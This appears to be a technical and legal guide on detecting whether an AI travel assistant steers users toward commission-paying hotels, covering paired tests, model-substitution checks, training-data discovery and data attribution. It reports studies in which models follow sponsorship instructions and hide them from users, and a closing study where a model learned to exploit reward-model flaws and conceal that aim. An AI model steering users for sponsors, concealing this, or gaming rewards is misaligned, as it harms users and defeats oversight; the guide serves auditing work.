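| Remove the commercial instruction from the system prompt | The company's own instruction affects recommendations | Deleting any sentence can change a model's answers | Company staff in a supervised session |

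An ordinary user can paste descriptions of both hotels into the chat, ask which one to book, and repeat the question with the names swapped. The user can also tell the assistant that hotel B pays a 20% commission. But a model may treat a claim in the user's message differently from a number in the company's data, so stating the commission in the chat is a poor substitute for changing the number itself.

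Swapping the partner label leaves each hotel's name, price and description in place, so a hotel's fame can't explain a shift in the recommendations. Removing the instruction goes further by comparing the product with a version in which the company asked for nothing, which is about as close to the user-interest baseline as an experiment can get. To answer the objection about deleted sentences, the investigator can also replace the instruction with a neutral one of similar length and check that the result is the same.

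A company may have two commercial terms that each lead to the same recommendation. Suppose the system prompt tells the travel assistant to prefer partner hotels, and the search step also lists hotels in order of commission. Removing the instruction might not change the recommendation, because the model still picks the hotel at the top of the list. Shuffling the list might not change it either, because the instruction is still there. The investigator should therefore remove each term separately and then all of them together.

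### Preserving a copy

Both queries in a pair have to draw on the same hotels at the same prices, and a live travel site can't guarantee that even for queries a minute apart. Companies also change and retire their models. When Maier and colleagues repeated the flight study by Wu and colleagues in May 2026, they could reach only two of the original four OpenAI models. One of them, GPT-4o, recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, well below the rate Maier and colleagues had inferred from the earlier figures. They thought the simplest explanation was that OpenAI had changed the model it offered under that name.

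A supervised session should use a preserved copy of the system. The copy has to include the model, the system prompt, the hotel catalogue, the code that filters and sorts hotels before they reach the model, and the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random each word choice is. If the travel company rents its model, only the developer can keep the weights, so a preservation demand has to reach the developer before it retires that version.

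The company's staff would probably run the queries while the investigator's expert watches. Both sides should agree beforehand on the number of queries and keep complete records of every input and output. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) distinguishes the model a platform shows its users from the one it shows an auditor, and points out that a platform can manipulate an audit more easily if it sees all the queries before answering any. The investigator can therefore hand over the queries in small batches, and can mix in some from the logs, which already record the deployed system's answers.

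### Checking that the copy is the deployed model

If the copy is genuine, replaying logged inputs should produce the same pattern of answers that users received. The inputs have to include everything the model read at the time, such as the system prompt and the search results.

The same prompt can produce different answers even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or word fragment). *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes running one prompt through a small open model, Qwen3-8B, under five conditions. Four outputs were identical, but the fifth, which the server had processed in a batch of eight, diverged at token 58. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), servers batch different users' requests together without telling them, and the batch size can change the order of the arithmetic. The resulting rounding differences can change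 which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

Engineers can prevent this variation between runs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from Qwen3-8B in 1,000 runs, but the fix reduced the system's throughput by about 61.5%. That slowdown is acceptable for a few thousand supervised queries, and the fix lets the company's expert reproduce the session exactly. The copy still won't match the logs exactly, because the live service presumably handled those requests without the fix.

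The investigator should instead compare distributions. Suppose the company replays 500 logged searches on the copy, 20 times each. For each search, the copy recommends hotel B with frequency p, and the 500 frequencies add up to 200. The log should contain about 200 recommendations of B. If the variance, Σp(1 − p), is 100, the standard deviation is 10. A log with 206 recommendations of B fits the copy well. A log with 235 is 3.5 standard deviations away, and a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times.

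That check covers only one outcome. Researchers have developed more general tests, mostly for customers who suspect that a provider has swapped the model they are paying for. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from two sources. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token, and then calculate

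(average similarity within source 1) + (average similarity within source 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sources)

If two sources run the same model, their answers resemble each other as much as answers from a single source do, and the test result is close to zero. An investigator can shuffle the answers between the two sources many times and recalculate to see how far from zero the result could fall by chance. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a compressed, watermarked or otherwise altered model. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024.

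Logs rarely contain ten answers to the same prompt, but *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method that needs only one. For each logged input, the copy generates perhaps 100 answers. The investigator scores these and the logged answer on the same scale, then records the logged answer's rank. If the same model produced all the answers, the ranks should be spread evenly from first to last across many inputs.

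For short answers such as a hotel's name, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) applies a chi-square test to each question and combines the results into one overall test. The combined test can detect a difference even if only a few questions show one.

The developer's staff can run a stricter check because they have the weights. The method in *DiFR* (2025) recalculates which token the model would have chosen at each step of a logged answer. At temperature zero, this requires only the weights and the input. At higher temperatures, the checker also has to know how the service picked tokens at random. If the developer recorded a cryptographic hash of the model's files at deployment, it is simpler to compare that with a hash of the copy.

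A failed test does not prove that the company has swapped the model. Compressed weights, fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) or an added prompt would also make the answers differ. Honest providers change their settings too, and a test that allows for this can become much less likely to detect a swap. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, studied providers that secretly answer 10% of requests with a cheaper model. In its main comparison, which used 200 requests, versions of Gao and colleagues' test and the rank test never detected the substitution after adjustment for ordinary differences in settings.

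TokenRhythm's own method measures how surprising each answer is under the claimed model, corrects for a shift that affects all the answers, and counts those that remain very unusual. It detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. In one setting, it completely missed an earlier release of the same model, even with 400 requests.

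Partial substitution matters in a steering case because companies often try new versions on a fraction of their users. If 10% of the travel company's users got a version tuned for revenue, a copy of the main version could pass the check and then appear neutral. The investigator should use the version field in the logs to test each version separately.

Available methods are still unreliable for closer variants. *CertClaim* (November 2026) reports that existing checks either flag honest providers or miss models derived from the claimed one, and that loosening the tolerance doesn't solve both problems. A pass also covers only the inputs tested, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns, so the investigator should replay hotel searches rather than general-knowledge questions. Deployment records and sworn testimony from the engineers who made the copy can fill some of the gaps.

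When sessions take place weeks apart, cheaper tests can check whether the model has changed in between. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requests a single token and compares the average probabilities that the API reports. It can detect one step of fine-tuning. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works even if the API reports no probabilities. It uses inputs for which two tokens are tied as the most likely output, because even a slight change to the model can then alter the output. Investigators could also use both methods to track a rented model from the day of the preservation demand, though an API leaves out parts of the consumer product.

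### Models that follow a sponsorship instruction

Wu and colleagues came close to testing the second change in the table, because they assigned sponsorship at random. Each trial offered a model two flights from New York to Mumbai. The sponsored one cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other about half as much. One version of the system prompt included the instruction "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines" and named three. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

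As described earlier, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Two rewordings of the instruction made no significant difference, so the result doesn't depend on one phrase.

Wu and colleagues also told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Most then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. The company therefore has to remove the commercial instruction before an investigator can estimate the user-interest baseline, because adding a sentence about putting users first doesn't reliably cancel it.

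The study shows that many models comply with a sponsorship instruction, but the researchers wrote that instruction themselves, so the study is not evidence that any product contains one. An investigator has to get that evidence from the company's dated system prompts, and can then run the same kind of experiment with the company's wording.

The replication is a useful warning about how such an experiment can go wrong. Maier and colleagues first rebuilt the study from its written description, and made three errors that they noticed only because their results disagreed with the published ones:

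- They used a language model to classify the answers and limited its output to 64 tokens. Some classifiers used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the software recorded every trial as "unclear". The rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7%, when they had expected about 65%.
- Some models put their answer in a different data field from the one the software read, so it stored an empty answer.
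- The classifier could read the model's private reasoning as well as its reply. When the reasoning contained the word "sponsor", the classifier concluded that the model had told the user about the sponsorship. The share of answers that concealed it came out at 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study.

An investigator testing a company's assistant for the first time has no published figure to compare results with, so someone should read a random sample of the raw answers. The measured rate of sponsored recommendations also depends on the classifier. Three classifiers run on the same 1,000 replies gave rates of 47%, 65% and 71%. The parties can avoid arguing about this later if they agree on definitions and check the labels by hand.

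Maier and colleagues also varied the commission the company would earn on a sponsored ticket. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising it from 1% to 20% moved the recommendation rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 moved it by about 80. The model followed the instruction to favour sponsors but hardly responded to how much they paid. If the travel assistant behaves the same way, changing the commission field would have little effect even if the instruction was steering users. A null result from that test alone therefore shouldn't clear the company.

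### Messages that sell and names that help

Wu and colleagues measured which option a model picked. Liu's *TourMart* measures whether a sales message changes the traveller's mind about a trip that the assistant has already picked. The traveller is also a language model, which scores the message for fit, trust, risk and urgency. A fixed formula then turns those scores and the price into a yes or no.

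Liu compared the assistant's message with the factual template in 143 matched cases. In 12 of them, the traveller accepted the trip after reading the assistant's message but not after reading the template. In one case, the reverse happened. The net difference of 11 cases is the 7.69 percentage point rise mentioned earlier. If the message made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand.

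Persuasive style could explain some of the gap, and so could disclosure, because the template stated the commission rate. Liu had written a second prompt that told the assistant to maximise the traveller's welfare instead of commission, but did not use it in this test. Comparing messages from the same assistant under the two prompts would have changed only its goal.

Liu does not claim that real customers would respond the same way. An investigator could use the design on the travel assistant by generating messages with and without the commercial instruction, showing them to human volunteers, and asking each volunteer to choose between real hotels.

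The most realistic pairs so far come from Microsoft researchers with access to advertising logs. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 2,000 retail ads and 878 job ads, along with the searches that triggered them. They replaced the advertiser's name wherever it appeared in the ad and left everything else unchanged. GPT-4o then rated each version's relevance to the search as good, fair or bad. They ran each version ten times because GPT-4o sometimes rates the same ad differently.

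A large, well-known retailer's rate of "bad" ratings was 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points lower than those of the five other retailers tested. A large job site's rate of ratings below "good" was 4.9 points lower than a smaller site's. To protect company data, the researchers shifted the published rates by undisclosed constants, which preserves these differences but hides the true levels. They also kept the retailers anonymous, so readers can't check whether any had commercial ties to Microsoft.

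The study tests the first change in the table. It is good evidence that a name alone can affect a relevance score, but it does not show that anyone benefited commercially or that users saw worse ads. It is still relevant to steering because advertisers with higher scores can win with lower bids in a relevance-weighted auction like the one for ChatGPT's ads.

### A test with 200 pairs

Suppose the travel company's staff run 200 pairs of queries on the preserved copy. Both queries in a pair use the same real search from the logs, with two suitable hotels, one of which pays a higher commission. The first query omits the commissions and the second includes them, as the live system does.

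| | Favoured hotel when revealed | Other hotel when revealed |
|---|---|---|
| **Favoured hotel when hidden** | 90 | 8 |
| **Other hotel when hidden** | 24 | 78 |

The assistant named the favoured hotel in 98 searches (49%) with commissions hidden and in 114 (57%) with commissions revealed. It switched towards the favoured hotel in 24 pairs and away from it in 8, a net change of 16 pairs, or 8 percentage points.

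The exact McNemar test uses only the 32 pairs that switched. If revealing the commissions had no effect, random variation would produce switches in both directions equally often, like tosses of a fair coin. The probability of at least 24 heads in 32 tosses is

[C(32,24) + C(32,25) + … + C(32,32)] / 2³² ≈ 0.0035

where C(32,24) is the number of ways to choose 24 tosses out of 32. Doubling this, to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.007. So chance is a poor explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the net change runs from about 2.6 to 13.4 points, which means that the test is much better evidence that an effect exists than of how large it is.

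The recommendation switched in 32 of the 200 searches when the commission changed, but some of these would have switched between two identical queries. These random switches go in both directions, so they don't bias the net figure, but they do make an effect harder to detect.

Comparing 57% with 49% as if they came from separate sets of searches would give a p-value of about 0.11. The paired test is more sensitive because it compares each search with itself, which removes the differences between easy and difficult searches.

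With very few switches, the test can't reach significance. When Liu repeated the *TourMart* test with a different model as the traveller, all five switches went in the same direction, but the smallest possible p-value with five is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. A larger sample of 270 cases produced eight switches, again all in one direction, and a p-value of 0.008.

An investigator with a limited number of queries can estimate how many pairs to request. If a share d of pairs will switch and the net change is δ, an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level requires roughly

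n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

With d at 16% and δ at 8 points, n is about 194, so 200 pairs are barely enough. Detecting a 4-point change takes about 780 pairs.

### How the pairs can mislead

Some changes produce inputs that would never occur in the real product. In the Microsoft study, all six substitute retailers received more "bad" ratings than the original advertisers, by 3 to 5 points. Perhaps the new names fitted the ads poorly, as when a general store's name appears in an ad written for a hat shop. The same mismatch could occur if an investigator gave a roadside motel the name of a luxury chain. Swapping names between similar hotels is safer, as is using commission rates the company has actually charged.

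The wording of the user's question also affects how often a model recommends sponsored options. Maier and colleagues found that asking first for a neutral comparison table, and then for the cheapest acceptable flight, reduced sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models. An investigator who worded questions this carefully would find almost no steering, even though users who simply asked for a flight were still being steered. Investigators can avoid this problem by using searches from the logs.

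The two options also have to be close enough in quality for a bias to change the choice. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* that a capable model will pick the better option despite its bias if the gap is large, and that with no gap a bias is hard to tell from random choice. In their shopping test, the best product meets all the user's requirements and each alternative misses exactly one. A model that would not recommend a flight at twice the price might still recommend hotel B at $110 over hotel A at $100. The investigator should test several price gaps, including small ones, where users would find steering hardest to notice.

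Rewordings of the same search are not independent evidence. Suppose the 200 pairs consist of 20 searches with ten rewordings each. All 24 switches towards the favoured hotels come from three searches, eight from each, and all eight switches away come from a fourth. The evidence is then three searches against one. If the commission had no effect, each of the four would have been equally likely to lean either way, and 10 of the 16 possible combinations give a net change of at least 16 pairs in either direction. The p-value is therefore 0.63, compared with 0.007 when every pair is treated as independent.

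Liu dealt with this problem by shuffling the "message" and "template" labels by scenario, so that all cases from the same scenario moved together. The Microsoft researchers' significance tests instead compared ten repeated runs of the same ads. The tests are good evidence that GPT-4o's ratings of those ads differed by more than random variation, but weak evidence that other ads would produce the same gap.

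Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. Besides the main result, Liu examined 36 combinations of two settings in the traveller's decision formula. If 36 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 84%. Liu therefore compared the largest effect among the 36 with the largest effect in each of 1,000 shuffles, and it remained significant. A simpler correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. By that rule, the travel company's p-value of 0.007 would remain significant if it were the lowest from at most seven tests.

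As with the baseline, the investigator should decide on the main test, how to match pairs and how to treat unclear answers before seeing any results. These choices can matter a lot. Matching the same *TourMart* data more strictly gives 409 pairs instead of 143, and a different effect size.

Even a perfect set of pairs can detect only the influence of what the investigator changed. The assistant named the favoured hotel in 90 of the 200 pairs whether or not it could see the commissions. That hotel may have been the better one in all 90, or the model may have learned from past revenue to prefer hotels of that kind. No change to the input would remove such a preference.

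## Examining the training data and reward signals

If the travel assistant learned to prefer hotels like B during training, the training material may show why. An investigator can get that material through training-data discovery, the compelled inspection of the examples, ratings and reward signals used to train a model.

### What to request

| Material | What it contains | Where a commercial term would show |
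|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Trillions of words from websites, books and other sources | Unusual amounts of sponsored reviews or the company's own marketing |
| Fine-tuning examples | Model conversations written by staff, contractors or another model | Answers that name partners more often than equal rivals, or a prompt that asked for such answers |
| Preference ratings | Pairs of answers, with a mark for the better one | Favoured items that win too often against equals |
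| Rating instructions | Guidelines for human raters and prompts for AI judges | A rule such as "prefer answers that lead to a booking" |
| Reward definitions | Code that turns ratings, clicks or sales into a training score | A term for revenue, margin or completed purchases |
| Clicks and purchases | Users' past behaviour, which the company feeds back into the ranking | Sales weighted by profit, or data from a period when the company promoted favoured items |

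The reward definition is the best place to start, because it is short and can state a commercial term outright. Suppose the travel company's code contains

reward = rating + 0.02 × commission in dollars

Hotel A pays $10 and hotel B pays $22, so a recommendation of B scores 0.24 more than an equally rated recommendation of A. Training therefore pushes the model towards B. A reward definition based on completed bookings is harder to judge, because a booking is some sign that the user liked the advice.

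Training on click and purchase data can preserve steering after the company has removed its original cause. Suppose an old instruction made the assistant name B in 8,000 searches and A in 2,000. Users booked B 320 times (4%) and A 120 times (6%). The company then deletes the instruction and retrains the assistant on past bookings. B looks almost three times as good as A if the training counts bookings, but A looks better if it uses booking rates. The investigator should ask which measure the company used and what period the data cover.

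Companies often have one model write training examples for another. The travel company could tell the first model to favour partner hotels, then train the second on the answers without including that instruction. The request should therefore cover both the examples and the prompts that produced them.

If the deployer rents its model, the developer holds many of these records, and a court might not make a company outside the lawsuit produce them. In September 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make OpenAI and Anthropic produce evidence for three lawsuits against Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026). The plaintiffs wanted evidence about downloading, licensing and the market for books. An investigator whose case concerns the developer's own model would have a stronger argument that those records are relevant.

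### How courts have handled inspection

Authors and publishers suing AI companies for copyright infringement have already obtained access to training data, though at first they had to inspect it on site. Futurism reported that OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let representatives of several authors, including Sarah Silverman, inspect its training data in a secure room at its San Francisco headquarters, on a computer without internet access.

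Searching the data in a secure room is slow and leaves the evidence on the company's machines. Lawyers for The New York Times and other newspapers spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's data, and OpenAI's engineers then accidentally erased evidence the lawyers had gathered, according to The Verge Today's *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024). An investigator who agrees to work this way should insist that someone outside the company keep a daily copy of the search results.

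Courts have since ordered companies to hand over data. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes an order for OpenAI to produce, under a security protocol, one training dataset whose size and technical details are under seal. In September 2025 a court ordered Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata of two collections of books, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026).

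The most detailed arrangement so far is in a suit by Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios against the image generator Midjourney. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes the protocol, which the two sides negotiated and a magistrate judge approved on 29 September 2026. Midjourney must list every place where it stores the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. It must then copy all of them, with captions and metadata, into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. The two sides split the cost of transfer and storage. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing, and the studios can question that person.

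The protocol came about because Midjourney invoked Rule 33(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a party answer a written question by producing the records that contain the answer. If an investigator asks the travel company which of its training examples mention hotel B, the company might likewise hand over all its training examples.

The sworn declaration is valuable because outsiders can rarely tell whether a dataset is complete. In September 2026 Meta said it had trained on only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period, and a federal judge replied that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

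Testimony can also reveal undisclosed search tools. The newspapers suing OpenAI say this happened in their case, when an employee was deposed for a second time. The court ordered the second deposition because the employee was unprepared for the first, according to the motion quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). OpenAI replied that the newspapers' case was weakening and that they were trying to invade other people's privacy (Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*).

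All these disputes concern copied works, so they are only indirect precedents for requesting ratings and reward code. But a request to investigate steering can be much smaller. Ratings of hotel answers take up far less space than a copy of the web and contain less material that belongs to other people.

### Searching for sponsors and rating rules

The easiest analysis is to read the rating instructions in full and search everything else. The search terms should include the favoured items, their parent companies, their product categories, affiliate links, and any euphemisms found in the company's email.

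A raw count of a hotel's mentions means little, because popular hotels appear often. In preference ratings, a better measure compares a name's appearances in answers marked better with its appearances in answers marked worse. A chain that appears in 900 answers marked better and 600 marked worse is worth investigating.

A keyword search will miss an answer that promotes a hotel without naming it, so it helps to have a language model read the examples too. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a system for checking fine-tuning datasets. One set of models summarises every part of the dataset, another model combines the summaries, and an AI agent then looks up individual examples and compares the fine-tuned model's answers with those it gave before fine-tuning. The language model could apply the definition of commercial manipulation in *Unknown Unknowns* (2026),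 which includes passing off the developer's affiliated products as neutral advice, adding an unattractive option to make another look good, and mentioning a product as if in friendly conversation.

The cost of having a model read the training data depends on the type of data. At $1 per million tokens, a model can read 260,000 rated pairs of 1,000 tokens each for $260. Reading 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text would cost $15 million, so an investigator would normally search that text by keyword and read random samples instead.

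A rule that raters should prefer partners is strong evidence that the company's interest influenced the training. Finding no such rule is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because a preference can be spread across thousands of ratings that each look reasonable alone.

### Whether reward rises with revenue

To look for such a spread-out preference, the investigator can test whether favoured items receive higher ratings than equally good rivals. Suppose the travel company's data contain 2,000 pairs of answers in which one recommends a favoured hotel and the other recommends a hotel of the same quality. Raters preferred the favoured hotel in 1,160 pairs, or 58%. If they had no preference, the expected share would be 50%, so

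standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0112

z = (0.58 − 0.50) / 0.0112 ≈ 7.2

A difference this large would occur by chance about once in a trillion samples. The 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 56% to 60%.

Many companies use ratings to train a reward model, which then scores new answers automatically. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer B to answer A is

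P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_A − r_B))

where r is the reward for each answer. A share of 58% corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32.

That small gap can have a large effect on the finished assistant. In the standard theory, fully optimised training multiplies the model's original chance of giving each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the chances to add up to one. The setting β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.32 multiplies the odds of recommending B over A by about 25, so an assistant that started at 50% would end up recommending B 96% of the time. With β at 1, it would do so 58% of the time. Real training usually stops before it reaches that optimum, but the investigator should still request β, since a company can't dismiss a lean in the ratings as harmless just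 because it is small.

The 58% figure is good evidence of a lean towards favoured hotels, but several innocent explanations remain:

- **Fame.** Raters may simply know the favoured chains. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that language models have brand preferences strong enough to give near-total dominance when products are otherwise identical, and that this dominance disappears when there is any difference in quality. Pairs matched on quality are therefore exactly where fame matters most. New raters can judge the same answers with invented hotel names.
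- **Price.** Favoured hotels often cost more, and raters may treat a high price as a sign of comfort. The investigator can check whether the lean persists in pairs where the favoured hotel is cheaper.
- **Writing.** The answers about favoured hotels may be longer or warmer. Putting both hotels into the same template removes this difference, though the company would still have to explain why its examples described partners more warmly.
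- **A few unusual raters.** If 40 raters each judged 50 pairs, and one rater's judgements have a correlation of 0.05 with each other, the sample is worth 3.45 times less than it appears to be. Then z falls to about 3.9, which chance still explains poorly.
- **The judge's taste.** If an AI model from another company did the rating, it may have preferences that have nothing to do with the travel company's commissions.

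Human raters also don't normally know what each hotel pays. If nobody told them, the company's earnings can't have influenced their judgements directly. But the company can choose which judgements to keep. If raters had split evenly, with 1,160 wins and 1,160 losses for the favoured hotels, discarding 320 of the losses would produce the same 58%. The request should therefore cover discarded ratings and the reasons for removing them.

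The company's staff can run the reward model on 4,000 answers in a short supervised session, and swapping the hotels' names in each pair doubles the work. Human judgements take longer. At two minutes per pair, three new raters would need 200 hours in total to judge all 2,000 pairs.

### Tracing an answer to its training examples

Data attribution methods estimate which training examples made a model give a particular answer. If the assistant recommends B, the investigator wants to know whether the recommendation comes from 500 conversations the marketing department supplied or from ordinary travel guides.

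Most methods are versions of the influence function, which gives training document d a score for its effect on answer q:

score = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

L is the model's error, which is low when the model considers the text likely. The gradient ∇L(d) describes how the error on the document responds to small changes in the model's weights, and ∇L(q) does the same for the answer. If the same changes would reduce both errors, learning the document probably made the answer more likely, and the score is high. The matrix H adjusts for how sharply the training error changes in different directions.

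Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested data attribution methods by teaching a small model fictitious facts. Because the facts existed nowhere else, the researchers knew which documents had taught each one. They checked what share of those documents each method ranked at the top.

A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each invented fact appeared in one training document, but less than 10% when each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents. The success rate of a second method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45% with the same change. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the test question reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero. Keyword search did well throughout because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

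These results are a problem for a steering case because a commercial preference would probably be spread across many differently worded conversations, mixed in with many unrelated ones about hotels.

Yu and colleagues found two causes that they could partly fix. The useful evidence in a document is often in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document dilutes it. The usual error measure also shrinks the gradient of any token that the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives a token a 99% chance, the gradient is only 1% as large as under the alternative they propose. A sales phrase that the assistant has memorized could therefore contribute almost nothing to the analysis. Using the alternative measure and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of the right documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

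Training data attribution is better at suggesting where to look than at proving a cause. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on larger networks. Different methods can also give different answers, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever one supports their claim. The company and the outside investigators should agree on the methods in advance. They could first test the methods on a copy of the assistant that the company has trained to prefer an invented hotel, to see whether the methods find the training examples responsible.

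Computing a gradient for every example is manageable for fine-tuning data, since it takes about as much computation as one round of training on that data. For pretraining text, the computation required is enormous.

### Retraining without the suspect data

The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect examples and see whether the preference disappears. Researchers treat retraining as the standard for judging attribution methods, but rarely use it on large models. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) explains that a rigorous check requires removing one example at a time and retraining each time, which takes too much computation.

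An investigator can avoid most of the computing needed to train a model from scratch, because a steering case needs only a few retrained models and usually only the last stages of training. Computing is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so one round of training on 260 million tokens of ratings takes nearly 60,000 times less than pretraining the same model on 15 trillion. Reinforcement learning takes more computing than this ratio suggests, because the model has to generate answers as it trains.

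Suppose the 2,000 pairs are the suspect data, and the company trains three versions of the assistant under each of three conditions. The table shows how often each version recommends a favoured hotel over an equal rival.

| Training data | Three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 54%, 55%, 56% | 55% |
| Without the 2,000 suspect pairs | 47%, 48%, 49% | 48% |
| Without 2,000 other pairs chosen at random | 54%, 55%, 56% | 55% |

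Removing the suspect pairs lowers the share by seven points, while removing the same number of other pairs has no effect. The repeated runs matter because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which alone could make two models differ by a few points.

If the company uses a reward model, it has to retrain that model first without the suspect ratings, because otherwise the reward model would pass the preference on to the assistant. The test also has to start from a version of the assistant that never learned from those ratings. Companies may not keep such versions, so a preservation demand should cover the saved copy of the model from each training stage, along with the training code and settings.

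Before any retraining, the investigator can run a less expensive test by asking each of those saved copies the same questions to find the stage at which the preference appeared. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, did this for brands. When 102 models named a brand in each of 42 categories and then picked one to recommend, the most common answer changed in 26 categories. For running shoes, the models usually named Nike but recommended Brooks.

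Parikh then studied three open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. Each model had to choose between the brand that models usually name and the one they usually pick. Training on example conversations had little effect on this choice. The next stage, in which the models learned from pairs of better and worse answers, shifted the choice towards the brand that models usually pick by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points.

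### Why clean-looking data doesn't clear a model

Parikh searched 260,000 of the pairs used for one model, looking for requests for advice in the relevant categories, and found the recommended brand in only three better answers and one worse one. Better answers that recommended Brooks therefore don't seem to explain the shift. Even if a company had wanted this shift for commercial reasons, a search for the sponsor's name would have found almost nothing.

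Parikh suspects that the preference came from the AI models that judged the answers. GPT-4o had rated all the pairs for one of the three models, and training moved that model's picks towards GPT-4o's favourite brands by about eight points (90% interval 2 to 14). This is suggestive, but Parikh had to use a later release of GPT-4o than the one that did the rating.

In the same study, models favored their own company's products in some cases but not others. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, while other companies' models did so in 15%. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did. It is impossible to tell from these figures whether anyone intended these differences.

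Experiments on "subliminal learning" provide even stronger evidence that a model can pick up a preference from unrelated data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with, say, cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a student model on the numbers alone. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the student sometimes developed the same obsession, giving answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in smaller open ones.

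The travel company could do something similar by accident. Suppose an old version of its assistant, instructed to favour partner hotels, writes the training conversations for a new version. An engineer then deletes every conversation that mentions a partner. The remaining conversations about visas and luggage look harmless, but the new version might still inherit some of the preference.

Researchers have mostly tested simple traits, such as a favourite animal or colour, so it is unclear how well a preference for high-commission hotels would transfer. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student started from different base models. As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. An investigator should therefore ask which model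 wrote the training data, what instructions it had, whether it shares a base model with the deployed assistant, and how the company fine-tuned the assistant.

Two recent studies affect what to test for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, such as similar colours, so a preference for one hotel might appear as a preference for others like it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) found that a preference learned from numbers can change the pictures an image generator produces. The paper also introduced weight lens, a method that identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights alone. The developer's staff could run such a method under supervision.

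### How often auditors find a planted objective

Researchers have hidden an objective in a model and asked teams to find it, to test whether auditors can discover what a model learned. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 study by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic.

Researchers first trained a model on invented documents describing 52 flaws in the reward models that companies use. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting most of these flaws. It also began to exploit flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim. An assistant could similarly learn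 to pursue bookings, even if no single training example contained that instruction.

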